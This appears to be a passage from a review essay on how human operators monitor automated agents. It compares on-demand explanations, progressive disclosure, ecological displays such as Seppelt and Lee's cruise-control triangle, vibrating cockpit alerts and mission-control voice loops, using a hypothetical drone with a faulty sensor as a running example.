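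Agreement also reduces the attention people give to explanations they are shown. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, 283 people predicted whether university students would drop out, then saw an AI's suggestion and made a final choice. They took about half as long over that choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. If a person and the AI made the same mistake, the person would give less scrutiny to the explanation that might reveal it. Push access removes the need to ask for an explanation, but people can still ignore one when they agree with the AI.

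A persuasive explanation may even discourage further questions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) examined when people click on the sources that accompany a chatbot's answer. For incorrect answers, people who clicked rated the justification 4.08 on average, while those who didn't rated it 4.87. For correct answers, the gap was much smaller (5.04 and 5.29). It isn't clear whether people clicked because the justification seemed weak or thought less of it after reading the sources. The paper suggests that explanations may reduce people's natural tendency to check sources, especially when they seem good. In Bahel's study, by contrast, an unrequested page led to more requests, perhaps because the tutoring program's first page raised questions that later pages answered, whereas a chatbot's explanation can seem complete.

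### When not asking makes sense

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people weigh, though not consciously, the time and effort an explanation takes against what they stand to gain from it, so low request rates don't have to mean that people are careless. Some of the evidence above fits this well. Mao's participants asked more when asking became easier, and Gregor's asked more when the problem needed their contribution. Of the seven students who dismissed the box in Bahel's study, four had already spent more than 27 seconds on the explanations, and parts of the text stayed the same from hint to hint.

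In the robot game, a right judgment was worth 70 points more than a wrong one, and asking for an explanation took away 5 points. Asking was therefore worthwhile only if it raised the chance of being right by more than 5/70, or about 7 percentage points. A player who was already 95% sure should not have asked, even if the explanation would have removed all doubt. By this rough calculation, players who asked about routes they expected may have asked too often. However, the calculation leaves out the threat of losing 400 points, which made asking worthwhile even when players had much less doubt.

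Reading little of an explanation can also be sensible. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, final choices that took less than 2 seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those that took more than 20 seconds. This suggests that people who spent little time often had little to gain from spending more. It doesn't show that deciding faster improves accuracy, because harder cases probably took longer.

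The weakness of this defense is that people weigh the benefit they expect, which may differ from the benefit they would get. Chan found that people undervalue useful explanations, which is one reason to doubt the defense. In Bahel's study, the four students who saw no need for an explanation had never opened one, so they were guessing at its value. The three who hadn't noticed the button could not have weighed the benefit of using it.

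An operator can also correctly judge the benefit of asking and still miss the fault. Suppose one in every 500 drone turns is faulty and each question takes 15 seconds of the operator's attention. Asking about every turn would take just over two hours per fault. Now suppose 20 of the 500 turns look odd, and the faulty turn is among them half the time. Asking about only those 20 takes five minutes and catches half the faults, which is ten minutes per fault caught. Asking about the other 480 would take two more hours and catch the other half, which is four hours per fault.

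With these numbers, an operator who asks only about odd turns is using their time well, unless preventing the loss of a drone is worth more than four hours of that time. The faults they miss look normal, and these also take the most time to find by asking. Urging the operator to ask more often would help little. Explanations that took less time would help more, and so would a notice that made the faulty turn look odd.

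### Telling saved effort from missed faults

An overall request rate can't show whether people are asking sensibly. An operator who questions 35 of 500 turns has a rate of 7% whether or not the faulty turn is among the 35. Researchers would need separate rates for harmless actions, faulty actions that look odd, and faulty actions that look normal.

Counts of requests for explanations are hard to interpret without knowing why people clicked. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), a study of a tool for assessing fairness, found that logs of how people used the tool did not correlate with their understanding or cognitive load. Some people hovered over details out of curiosity and others out of confusion, but their behavior looked the same in the logs. Some uncertain users also went back to a general information page instead of opening the explanation next to the item that puzzled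 them, so a count of requests for that explanation would have missed them.

The lack of a click is just as ambiguous, because people can check an agent in other ways. An operator who opens drone four's camera feed without pressing "why?" has checked the agent better than one who reads the explanation and does nothing. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a study of decisions made with the help of a language model, therefore logged both clicks on the model's links and people's own internet searches. It also recorded whether people accepted the model's answer and whether their final answer was correct. These records let researchers distinguish people who skipped the links because they had checked elsewhere from people who didn't check at all. Eye tracking would also show whether someone had noticed the "why?" button.

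The most telling test would be to show people some of the explanations they didn't ask for. In a simulator with planted faults, operators would first decide whether to ask about each action. For a random sample of the actions they were about to allow without asking, the console would display the explanation anyway. If the operators rarely changed their minds, or changed them for the worse, they lost nothing by not asking. If they often stopped a faulty action they had been about to allow, they had misjudged what the explanation was worth. The researchers would have to weigh the extra reading time against the faults caught. They could also vary how serious the consequences of a missed fault were, to see whether operators asked more often when more was at stake.

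## What people gain when they do ask

People who ask for an explanation may get more from it than people who find one already on the screen. They can ask when they are ready to read the answer, and they can ask about what concerns them instead of searching through reasons they never doubted. Between questions, the screen stays clear for other work. Having to ask may also make people think harder, because they must first decide what they want to know.

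Keeping the screen clear matters because more information can leave people understanding less. *From Review to Reuse* (2026), a paper on AI software agents, cites several studies in which showing more of an agent's steps made its behavior harder to follow. A report by Australia's defence research organization, DST Group, warns that too much transparency information may overwhelm an operator. Tired shift workers interviewed for *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) often stopped reading long texts after the first sentence, and AI experts in the same project described existing explanations as "complete information overload".

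### Choosing what to read

Vered, Howe and colleagues (2020), in *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents*, compared two ways of reading an agent's reasoning in a simulation with several vehicles. Operators either had to step through the explanation in a fixed order ("sequential transparency") or could request the parts they wanted ("demand-driven transparency"). They trusted the agent more with demand-driven transparency, and their performance and the system's usability were at least as good, and sometimes better.

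The same five researchers had described an experiment with this design two years earlier in *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), a workshop collection organized by Madumal, Singh and colleagues. Thirty-six students used various unmanned vehicles to watch over assets at sea and on land, following set protocols and responding to alerts. In each scenario, a planning agent recommended two plans, and the student had to pick the better one or say that neither was suitable.

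The researchers divided the agent's reasoning into levels based on Endsley's model of situation awareness and displayed it in tabs in a corner of the screen. The lowest level contained only the recommendation. The next gave the facts as the agent perceived them, such as the weather. The level above gave what the agent inferred from those facts, for example that the weather might ground an aircraft, followed by its predictions and how uncertain they were.

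Students who could open the tabs as they liked took about 15% less time (p = 0.04) and rated their trust in the agent higher (4.04 versus 3.66, p = 0.01). They also scored higher on the task (55% versus 51%) and rated usability slightly higher, but chance could easily explain both differences (p = 0.31 and p = 0.25). The researchers concluded that choice had also reduced workload, but their only evidence in the 2018 report was the shorter time, and people can work faster without finding the work easier.

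It is hard to say whether the extra trust was good. Vered and colleagues wanted to raise trust because operators often underuse planning agents. But the students' scores were low in both versions, and trusting an agent more did not clearly help them choose better plans.

The bigger limitation is that the comparison was with a fixed sequence, an unusually slow kind of push because people have to go through every part before they can decide. Much of the time saved may be the time it takes to step through tabs that nobody needed. A display with all the reasoning in view would also let people skip parts. The experiment therefore supports letting operators choose what to read, but it doesn't show whether they should have to ask for it.

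Each scenario also gave the student two plans and a decision to make, so no student had to notice that something needed attention, which is what drone four's operator failed to do.

### More questions than "why?"

The students' tabs came in a few fixed types, but people's questions vary more. Lim and Dey (2009) found that users of context-aware applications, which act on what their sensors detect about a person's situation, ask a wider range of questions than earlier software of this kind could answer. That software could explain what it had done, why, why it had not done something else, and which input values it had used. A later toolkit could generate answers to eight types of question, adding how to get a particular result, what would happen if conditions changed, what the application could do, and how certain it was.

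For drone four, some of these questions would be much more useful than others. Asking "why?" would reveal the disagreement between sensor and map, and asking "what if it keeps going?" would show that the battery won't last. Asking how certain the drone is might do harm, because the answer could be a reassuringly high number.

This variety is a good argument for pull. Showing the answers to all eight questions for all six drones would put 48 answers on the screen at once, most of them irrelevant at any given moment. But the variety also gives the operator more chances to pick the wrong question.

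### A short message first

In progressive disclosure, an interface gives everyone a short message and reveals more on request. It began as a way to hide advanced controls from beginners, who then made fewer early mistakes. Springer and Whittaker (2018) proposed using it for explanations in *Progressive Disclosure*, after two studies of the E-meter, a program that rated how positive or negative a piece of writing was.

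The E-meter rated the emotion in a person's writing using the emotional weights of 600 words. One version had only a gauge for the whole text. The other also colored individual words as the person typed, to show how each one affected the rating. In the first study, 74 people wrote about an emotional experience with each version. Before trying them, they expected the version with colored words to be more accurate. Afterwards they split 37 to 37 over which they would rather use again. Thirteen people found the colors distracting, although NASA-TLX scores showed no difference in workload.

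Some people preferred the plain gauge for worrying reasons. Nearly a quarter of those who chose it thought it took the context of their writing into account, but both versions ran on the same model, which used only individual words. The gauge also hid mistakes that the colors exposed. One person rejected the version with colored words because it had marked "isolated", which expressed their most negative thought, as unimportant. A simple display can be popular partly because it hides errors. That does little harm in a mood gauge, but on a drone console the operator is responsible for finding errors.

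The colors could also mislead people. The model gave "I" a slightly negative weight, which is consistent with research linking frequent use of the word to low mood. Several participants thought this was a mistake. More detail gives people more to object to, and some of their objections will be wrong.

In the second study, Springer and Whittaker interviewed 12 students. Half saw the colors while typing. The other half finished writing, then pressed a button labeled "How was this rating calculated?" With so few people and only ten usable recordings, the study can't show which arrangement worked better, but it does show what some people do with a detailed answer. One student was puzzled that most of the colored words were green while the gauge leaned negative, then worked out that a few strong words such as "upset" must count for more. Another had seen every colored word and still wanted to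 press the button again, hoping for bullet points on why the program worked as it did.

Springer and Whittaker proposed a series of answers for such a button. The first press would show a one-sentence explanation that the rating came from the positive and negative weights of the words. The second would highlight the few words that mattered most, and later presses would add the remaining words, the source of the data and a summary of the model. This is sensible, though they did not test the full series.

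Operators could save time by opening the full reasoning for only some turns. Suppose drones make roughly 100 turns in a shift, and each turn has a short line that takes 3 seconds to read and full reasoning that takes another 15. Reading everything would take 30 minutes. Reading every line and opening the full reasoning for 10 turns would take seven and a half minutes. With only a button for requesting explanations and no short lines, the operator would spend two and a half minutes reading 10 explanations, but would have to choose those turns by watching an icon move.

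The first line matters most because it determines which turns the operator investigates. "Avoiding obstacle" applies to drone four's faulty turn and to every harmless one. Adding just three words, "none on map", would help distinguish the faulty turn.

Short messages can also take more attention than their length suggests. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment using news articles with notes disclosing AI use. One-line notes led to longer fixations and more eye movements, but detailed notes did not. Interviews suggested that the short notes left readers wondering what the AI had done. Readers' workload ratings did not differ, and their ideal was still a note that gave details on demand.

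### Detail in steps

The advantage of progressive disclosure could come from showing less information or from showing it gradually. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) describes an experiment that separated the two. Thirty-two people each read either a summary or a detailed account of the data behind a tool that recommends real estate, presented either all at once or in steps. They then rated their workload on the NASA-TLX and wrote a critique of the tool. The researcher assessed the critiques for accuracy, specificity and whether they identified problems with the data.

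People who received the detailed account in steps wrote the best critiques, and their workload was similar to that of people who read a summary. The same detail shown all at once did not consistently lead to better critiques than a summary did. Revealing a summary in steps helped little, presumably because there was little to divide up. Participants found summaries more comfortable, but this did not improve their critiques. Designers who choose an explanation by user preference may therefore choose one that does not produce the best critiques.

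These results are tentative because only about eight people tested each version. The participants' whole task was to study an explanation and criticize the tool. They had no drones to watch, and the real estate tool did nothing while they read. Still, the experiment suggests that people who have a reason to read can handle a lot of detail if they control the pace.

### Does asking make people think?

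People who see an AI's answer at the start may anchor on it and judge everything else against it, according to the review of earlier work in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025). One remedy is to have people answer first and see the AI's advice afterwards. Pull access gives operators a similar opportunity, since they can form their own view of a route before opening the drone's reasons, but it doesn't require them to. According to several studies in the review, when answering first seems to improve people's decisions, they may just be moving closer to the AI's advice, including when it is wrong.

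If asking encourages thought, it might help some people more than others. Early research suggested that people with a high need for cognition gain the most from help on demand. *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cau and Spano, 2025) tested for such differences in a task with data on job applicants. Participants could request one of four types of explanation, which covered the AI's individual decisions, its general behavior, the data it had learned from, or a mixture of these. No type improved accuracy or reduced overreliance significantly more than the others. People with a high need for cognition or strong curiosity did not do significantly better than the rest either. Because all four types were on demand, the study doesn't show whether asking for explanations is better than being shown them automatically.

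In the study, people who requested help were less confident. People who scored high on one of the two curiosity questionnaires asked less often, the opposite of what one might expect. Cau and Spano suggest that seeking help may undermine confidence, but it seems at least as likely that people ask because they are unsure. If so, pull access gives explanations to people who know they are in doubt.

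Their other experiments suggest that need for cognition is a poor guide. In the loan study from *Exploring the impact*, 288 people decided on applications with various kinds of AI help, and those with a high need for cognition were no more accurate than the others and reported a similar cognitive load. In another experiment (Cau and Spano, 2025), when the AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations of the individual decision reduced overreliance among people with a low need for cognition but increased it among people with a high one. The loan study displayed its explanations without a request, so it provides little evidence about the effect of asking. Still, only the tutoring and music studies support giving the button to people with a high need for cognition and the automatic page to everyone else, and those studies mostly concern how much people read.

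### When asking is enough

The favorable results come from people who knew they had something to judge. Vered's students had to choose a plan, and the readers of the real estate explanation had to write a critique. A drone operator is in the same position before take-off, when the operator has to approve six routes on the console. The drones are still on the ground, so reading uses no battery time, and responsibility for the approval gives the operator a reason to look. A short summary of each route, with a button that shows the full reasoning, would probably be enough. Printing the full reasoning for all six routes could make the doubtful one harder to find.

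The button is much less useful if one of these conditions is missing. An operator approving the fortieth route of the week has a decision to make and plenty of time, but little reason to open the reasoning if the previous 39 routes were fine. If a drone reports a strange obstacle two minutes before its battery runs too low, the operator has a reason to ask but hardly any time to read. Drone four's operator had enough time to ask, but no sign that the turn needed a decision.

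## Displays that keep an automated system's state in view

A continuous display could have given drone four's operator a sign of trouble without any request, but operators can miss information that is always on the screen. Airliners always show their autopilot's mode, and pilots often fail to look at it. AeroSafety World (2008) quotes Boeing researchers who found that 30 to 40% of mode changes go undetected, even though a green box briefly highlights each new label.

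Some designers have replaced the display's mode label with a graphic showing how close the system is to its limits. Others convey the system's state through touch, sound or peripheral vision, so that the signal competes less with the screens the operator is already reading.

### Drawing the limits of the work

Complex technical workplaces usually gave every sensor its own indicator. Vicente and Rasmussen called these "rote instruments" and argued that operators need smarter ones, because the unaided eye can't see the properties that matter to their goals. Suppose a cooling tank has one meter for inflow and another for outflow. Each reading can look normal while the tank slowly empties, and the operator finds out only by subtracting one from the other. A better display might draw the two flows as bars, one above the other, and join their ends with a line. The line is vertical when the flows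 match and slants when they don't, so the operator can see that the tank is losing water without doing the subtraction.

*Ecological interface design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) proposed a general framework for such displays. Designers analyze the work to find the limits it imposes, such as the balance of mass and energy in a power plant. They then show those limits alongside the system's current state, so that an approaching breach appears as a shrinking gap or a distorted shape.

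The framework aims for displays that do not make people think harder than the task requires and that support all three levels at which people control things: practiced skill, familiar rules and reasoning from knowledge. With the slanting line, an operator can adjust a valve by eye, recognize a known leak and follow the procedure, or work out the cause of a loss nobody has seen before.

The word "ecological" comes from the psychologist James Gibson's work on how animals and people guide their movements by what they see around them. *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) connects the method to Gibson's "field of safe travel", the area ahead into which a driver can safely steer. A driver sees most of this field through the windshield. Operators in nuclear control rooms had all the necessary data but no such view, because nothing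 on the panels made the relations between the numbers stand out.

Pilots also lose the natural view in cloud or at night. Van Paassen and colleagues describe a display that draws the aircraft's climbing ability over a computer-generated picture of the terrain ahead. If a ridge stands higher than the line for a straight climb, the pilot can see that climbing straight ahead won't clear it, without having to compare rates of climb with distances.

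Ecological displays don't have a common look. John Flach, who helped develop the approach, says in *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?* (2018) that the title's question is impossible to answer, because the name refers to a process for exploring a field of work, not a type of picture.

For the survey drones, a useful display might be a map that shades the area around the base from which a drone could still fly home on its remaining charge. As drone four flew east, its icon would move toward the edge of its shaded area while that area shrank. The gap between the icon and the edge would show the size of the intervention window.

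Such a map needs the drone's position and charge and perhaps the wind, but nothing from the dirty sensor, so designers who had never thought of dirty sensors could still have drawn it. This is the method's greatest attraction, since Vicente and Rasmussen intended it for events that an automated system's designers had not anticipated. But the map doesn't show why the drone turned, and a necessary detour around a mast would look the same at first. The line of text with "none on map" would have shown the mistake as soon as the drone turned, whereas the gap would have taken a minute or two to look worrying.

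### A cruise control that shows how near it is to its limits

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front by adjusting the accelerator and brake. It can use only part of the car's braking power, and its radar can lose track of the car ahead. Many drivers don't know about these limits. In a study for the US road safety agency NHTSA, only two participants understood that the system in their own car did not detect stopped vehicles.

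Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, designed an ecological display to make these limits apparent while driving. It consists of a single yellow shape on a small screen on the dashboard. Three quantities control the shape:

- **Time headway** is the gap to the car ahead divided by the driver's own speed. It sets the shape's vertical position, so the shape sinks as the driver follows more closely.
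- **Closing speed** is the driver's speed minus the speed of the car ahead. It sets the width.
- **Time to collision** is the gap divided by the closing speed. Its inverse sets the height, so the shape grows taller as a collision gets nearer.

When two cars travel at the same speed, the time to collision is infinite, which no display can draw, but its inverse is zero. The inverse also rises faster and faster as a collision approaches. Together with the growing width, this makes the shape loom like an object rushing toward the driver.

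Suppose both cars are traveling at 25 meters per second (56 mph), 37.5 meters apart, when the one in front brakes hard and loses 7.5 meters per second of speed every second. If the driver's car doesn't slow down, the quantities change as follows:

| Time since the car ahead braked | Gap | Time headway | Closing speed | Time to collision | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 37.5 m | 1.5 s | 0 m/s | infinite | none |
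| 1 second | 33.75 m | 1.35 s | 7.5 m/s | 4.5 s | 0.08 g |
| 2 seconds | 22.5 m | 0.9 s | 15 m/s | 1.5 s | 0.51 g |

The last column gives the steady braking that would just prevent a collision if the car ahead slowed no further, where 1 g is the acceleration of gravity. Seppelt and Lee's cruise control could brake at no more than 0.28 g. One second after the car ahead brakes, the headway has fallen by only a tenth, and a driver judging by distance might see little wrong. After two seconds, preventing a collision takes nearly twice the braking that the cruise control can provide.

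Apart from scaling and the shape's minimum size, the area of the triangle on the dashboard is proportional to the braking needed. With a closing speed v and a gap d, the braking needed is v²/2d. The inverse of the time to collision is v/d, so a triangle of width v and height v/d also has an area of v²/2d. In the example, the area grows sixfold between the first second and the second, and drivers can see this growth without knowing the maths.

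When the driver's car is closing in, or both cars are traveling at the same speed, the shape is a triangle that points down like a yield sign. When the car ahead pulls away, the shape turns smoothly into a trapezoid, which Seppelt and Lee meant to look unthreatening. A fixed dashed line near the bottom marks a headway limit of about 1.5 seconds, and two slanting ones mark the limit of the cruise control's braking. Once the triangle crosses the slanting lines, the driver has to do any further braking.

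### What drivers did with the display

Seppelt and Lee tested the display with 24 people in a driving simulator, giving it to some of them at random. Each person made four 20-minute drives and could switch the cruise control on and off freely in two of them. The cruise control's limits were modeled on those of a 2004 Mercedes-Benz. In heavy traffic, the car ahead repeatedly braked harder than the cruise control could. In rain, the radar lost the car ahead for up to about five seconds at a time. The drivers knew the maximum braking power. The researchers pointed out the display's shapes and lines but did not explain what the lines meant.

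The display affected when drivers intervened in traffic. Drivers who had it braked after about the same delay regardless of how badly the cruise control failed. Those without it braked later overall, and their delay grew with the severity of the failure. Drivers with the display were about 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead when they braked, while the others were closer. There were five collisions without the display and none with it. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.025) if the collisions were independent, but one careless driver could have caused several of them.

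The evidence on reliance is weaker. Seppelt and Lee conclude that the display led drivers in traffic to rely on the cruise control more appropriately, by switching it off before it failed. But between failures, both groups had it on about two thirds of the time. The researchers also sorted 163 interventions into eight clusters by speed, distance and how hard the driver braked. One cluster contained ten interventions made in traffic before the car ahead braked hardest, and drivers with the display made eight of them. Among eight clusters, one such difference (p = 0.035) could be due to chance.

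Across all the clusters, the display did not significantly change how drivers intervened or what share of their interventions counted as safe. In traffic, 34 of the 49 interventions with the display fell into the clusters that Seppelt and Lee labeled unsafe, compared with 31 of the 40 without it. The display seems to have helped drivers brake in time once the cruise control was failing more than it helped them take over beforehand.

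The display did not seem to take much of the drivers' attention. While driving, participants listened to descriptions of restaurants and answered questions about them. In rain, those with the display began their answers after 2.9 seconds on average, and those without it after 4.1 seconds. The difference in traffic was similar but just short of statistical significance, and both groups answered about as accurately. Perhaps the display saved drivers the effort of judging the gap. However, the restaurant task involved listening and speaking, while the display was a picture on the dashboard, so drivers might have done worse on a task that also required looking.

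A continuous display described in *Enhancing Driver Car Following Performance with a Distance and Acceleration Display* also improved drivers' car following. Users tended to disagree that it was distracting (4.0 on a scale from 1 to 10) and disagreed more firmly that it gave too much information (2.9).

Seppelt and Lee suggest that informing drivers continuously may work better than warning them when the automation fails. They did not test this, because their comparison group had neither a display nor a warning. In the NHTSA study, when critical events exceeded the cruise control's limits, only one driver failed to respond to its alerts, although nearly all participants misunderstood at least one of those limits. A well-timed alert may therefore achieve much of what the triangle display did.

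Drivers in the experiment also met failures far more often than they would on real roads. Anyone who left the cruise control on met 44 in 20 minutes, about one every 27 seconds. Seppelt and Lee point out that people neglect to watch automation that has worked well for a long time, so the display might help even more when failures are rare. That is possible, but people may neglect the display for the same reason, and a 20-minute drive cannot settle the question. A driver who has seen the triangle stay within its lines for six months has little reason to look at it, and the screen, which sits 8 degrees to the side of the driver's line of sight and 11 degrees below it, helps only if the driver notices it.

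### When the sensors fail

In the rain, the display had no significant benefit. It used the same radar as the cruise control. When the radar lost the car ahead, the cruise control sped up toward its set speed of 55 mph, while the shape on the dashboard froze at its last position. The driver saw a steady, safe-looking gap on the screen while the real gap shrank. When the radar recovered, the shape jumped to where it should have been.

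Seppelt and Lee had anticipated this and built in a continuous display of uncertainty. As the rain grew heavier, the shape faded from bright yellow to pale yellow and finally to light gray to show drivers that the information was becoming less reliable. They concluded that the fading was not an effective cue and that it masked a better one, the freezing and jumping of the shape. They suggest lowering the resolution of the image instead when the data are poor.

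The test of the fading color was weak. Most drivers didn't trust the cruise control in heavy rain and switched it off, so they braked in response to a sensor failure only 46 times. Drivers could also see and hear the rain, so they had a warning without the dashboard. Even so, the masking is a flaw in the design, because dimming the display to signal doubt makes it harder to read just when the driver should look closely. A mark that grew more prominent as the data got worse would avoid this problem.

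A picture can make bad data look convincing. Suppose the drone console drew a map of nearby obstacles from each drone's forward sensor. Drone four's false obstacle would appear with crisp edges, and the detour around it would look reasonable. An operator reading raw sensor values might be more suspicious. The shaded range map would still work because it uses none of the forward sensor's data. A map that drew sensor readings and charted obstacles in different colors would also work. Where possible, designers should display an agent's limits with data that the agent isn't using for the decision in question.

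Ordinary sensor noise appears to be less of a problem. In St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente's *Ecological interface design and sensor noise* (2013), participants controlled a simulated heating and water system while the researchers gradually made its readings noisier. At every noise level, those with an ecological display reached their targets significantly faster than those with another interface. But noisy readings scatter visibly, so an operator can see that something is wrong, whereas a radar that freezes or a sensor that reports an obstacle with full confidence produces a clean, steady picture.

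Like low-confidence pop-ups, displays of an agent's uncertainty can show only the problems the agent can measure, such as rain.

### The cost of finding what to draw

Designing the right display takes a lot of preparation. According to van Paassen and colleagues, Vicente's handbook sets out five steps of analysis, beginning with the work environment. Starting there allows designers to depart radically from existing displays, but it requires them to understand the physics or economics of the work before they can sketch anything. Methods that begin with users' present tasks are better suited to gradual improvements.

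Designers then have to choose the time span a display covers. A pilot avoiding a mountain thinks in seconds, so the terrain display includes how long the aircraft takes to pull up into a climb. Another display that van Paassen and colleagues describe helps pilots manage a whole route to arrive on time. It leaves out such brief maneuvers because they make no difference over an hour. Most ecological displays for vehicles cover one time span, and as of 2018 nobody had designed one that integrated several.

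The drone operator would need to follow at least two processes that run at different speeds. Dodging a mast takes seconds, while running out of charge takes minutes. A display that showed one very well could fail to show the other, and showing both for six drones would bring back some of the clutter that ecological displays are supposed to remove.

The aviation industry has standardized its instruments and certifies pilots on them, so van Paassen and colleagues expect any ecological display to be added to the existing equipment at first. Pilots would then have more to look at until regulators allow other equipment to be removed.

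The analysis can show what people need to know, but not whether they will understand the display. Lee, Hoffman and colleagues say in *Application of ecological interface design to driver support systems* that it isn't possible to anticipate how drivers will perceive and respond to such displays, so they ran two experiments comparing three ecological displays with a traditional one. Every new display needs tests like these, which add to the work of the analysis.

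Proponents of the method have acknowledged such problems. In *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* (2014), Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek write that many applications, including their own, led to usability concerns and misconceptions. They expect the word "ecological" to become redundant as designers focus on pictures that support "productive thinking". This is probably a sensible approach. The designer of a drone console can adopt the shaded range map on its merits without carrying out all five steps, but might then miss a limit that the full analysis would have revealed.

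The expense is easiest to justify where mistakes have serious consequences, the same equipment stays in use for decades, and physical laws set the limits. It is harder to justify for an agent whose tasks change every week, because a display designed last month may leave out the limit that matters today.

### Signals on the skin and at the edge of vision

Even an excellent display helps only when someone looks at it. Sarter argues in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* that cockpit automation relies too heavily on displays that pilots must look at directly. Pilots can read these only one at a time, so they don't see a change on one display while they are reading another.

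Sarter takes three requirements for a better signal from the researcher David Woods. People should be able to notice the signal while doing other work, it should give some idea of what the interruption is about, and they should be able to judge whether to respond without giving it their full attention.

Sklar and Sarter (1999) tested vibration as a way to alert pilots to mode changes. Twenty-one certified flight instructors flew a simulated airliner and had to report when its automation changed mode without a command from them. A third of the group had only the usual visual label. Another third instead wore a small, pager-like device that vibrated on the inside or outside of the wrist to indicate which of two kinds of change had occurred. The remaining third had both.

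Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) reports that pilots with only the label noticed 83% of the changes, while both groups with the vibrating device noticed nearly all of them. The device also shortened response times, from five seconds to about two for one event and by about a second for most others.

The advantage was greatest when pilots were busiest. Sarter reports that detection by touch remained almost perfect under the heaviest workload. The vibrations did not make pilots worse at following the flight path or noticing other events, such as nearby traffic. Pilots misinterpreted only 7 of 168 vibrations, so even a signal this simple can carry a little information about what has changed.

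The device vibrated only when the mode changed, so technically it sent notices. But like a continuous display, it reported every change without filtering out the unimportant ones. It could therefore become as tiresome as the drone console that printed a line for every harmless turn.

Nikolic and Sarter (2001) kept the signal visual but designed it for the edge of vision, which is good at detecting movement and changes in brightness. They compared the standard label with a more conspicuous version of it and with a colored strip across the bottom of both monitors. Pilots detected significantly more of the unexpected mode changes with these two signals than with the standard label, again without doing worse at their other tasks. They also made only one mistake in 576 when telling apart the two colors that stood for different kinds of change.

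Visual signals nevertheless worked less well than touch, and pilots with the peripheral signals still missed many changes. A later experiment by Orr, Nikolic and Sarter suggested that one reason is that a light coming on is much easier to miss against a moving background with objects of a similar color, which modern cockpit screens usually have. Stress can also narrow the field of view, although Sarter notes that this seems to affect pilots less than other people because they are practiced at dividing their attention among many displays.

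Touch has weaknesses too. Pilots sometimes missed a vibration when the arm with the device was busy, for example with the controls, and other vibrations in a real cockpit might mask it. An operator whose hands are busy in an emergency could miss the signal for the same reason. Sarter also cites evidence that people detect a signal more reliably when it comes through the sense they expect. If nearly every alert on the drone console were visual, its operator might be slow to notice a rare one on the wrist.

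The gain in speed matters only when there is very little time. Three seconds would greatly help the driver in the cruise-control example, but would hardly help drone four's operator, who had three minutes. Catching changes that people would otherwise miss is the more important gain. The pilots in Sklar and Sarter's study knew that they had to watch for mode changes. Pilots on a routine flight have less reason to expect one, and Boeing's figures suggest that they miss more of them, so touch cues may help more there than they did in the simulator.

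Neither experiment tested whether pilots understood the consequences of a change. A vibration would presumably lead more pilots to look at a label such as "VNAV ALT" without making the label clearer. Such signals help most with perceiving a change, the first level of situation awareness, and need to direct pilots to a display that supports the other two levels.

### Overhearing other people's work

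Norman wanted automation to provide feedback like the talk among a good crew. NASA's space shuttle mission control depended on such talk. Controllers wore headsets connected to "voice loops", audio channels on which everyone tuned in could hear everyone who spoke. For *Voice Loops as Coordination Aids in Space Shuttle Mission Control*, Patterson, Watts-Perotti and Woods observed controllers for more than 130 hours, during parts of four missions and 27 simulations.

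About 16 controllers sat in the front room, each responsible for a system such as electrical power and supported by specialists in back rooms. Each controller typically listened to at least four voice loops at once. One carried the flight director's conversations with the front room, another carried exchanges with the astronauts, a third carried the controller's talk with their own specialists, and a fourth was for conferences with related teams. Controllers turned up the loops that mattered at the moment and turned down the rest.

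In one simulation, the controller for mechanical systems saw an abrupt change in her data. She listened to the astronauts' loop for signs of trouble on board and to the flight director's loop to find out whether other teams were seeing strange readings too. She then heard the electrical controller tell the flight director that a power line had failed, which explained her data. She called the electrical controller only after hearing this, to ask whether the line could be repaired. She knew what to ask because of what she had overheard, and someone who relies on a "why?" button lacks that guidance.

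Overhearing also gives people time to prepare. During the ascent of a real mission, STS-76, the mechanical team noticed that hydraulic fluid was leaking at 0.3 to 0.6% a minute, below the 1% that would have forced an abort. When their front-room controller announced the leak, many others tuned in to the team's loop. When they were asked soon afterwards how their systems would cope if the mission lasted three days instead of seven, they had already begun to work out the answer.

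Listening in doesn't interrupt the people who are speaking. The flight director could follow a team's diagnosis as it developed without asking for an update. Controllers who needed to talk to another team first listened to its loop to judge whether it was a good time to interrupt.

Patterson and colleagues contrast this with an imaginary system that would let every controller see everyone else's screens. It would give controllers more data but less understanding, because specialists on the loops had already turned their readings into statements such as "there is a hydraulic leak". The loops also offered different amounts of detail. Conversations with the flight director were short and limited to important matters, while the details stayed on the specialists' loop for anyone who wanted them. This is a spoken form of progressive disclosure, except that listeners hear the short version whether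 or not they ask for it.

An automated agent that spoke in this way would first have to interpret its own situation correctly. Drone four, for example, would have mistakenly announced an obstacle. In mission control, any listener who knew better could speak up, but a lone operator with six talking drones has no such colleagues. The operator would also have to listen to all six drones. Patterson and colleagues expect that a single loop for everybody would be too slow and would force people to listen to everything.

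The study explains why experienced controllers value the loops, but it doesn't measure how much the loops improve their work because it didn't include a control room without them. Learning to monitor the loops also takes time. Patterson and colleagues quote research on aircraft carriers by Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, who found that the constant chatter makes little sense to an outsider at first. Seasoned crew members monitor it for anything unexpected more than they listen to it.

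Voice loops offer the best answer to the objection that an unchanging signal will fade from notice. Their chatter is meant to fade until a change in it brings the listener's attention back. A triangle on a dashboard or a hum in the operator's headphones could work the same way, as long as a fault changes the signal more than ordinary events do. If each drone's hum had risen in pitch with every detour, the operator would have learned by lunchtime to ignore a rising pitch, and drone four's would have sounded like all the others.

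## What constantly visible reasoning does to accuracy and workload

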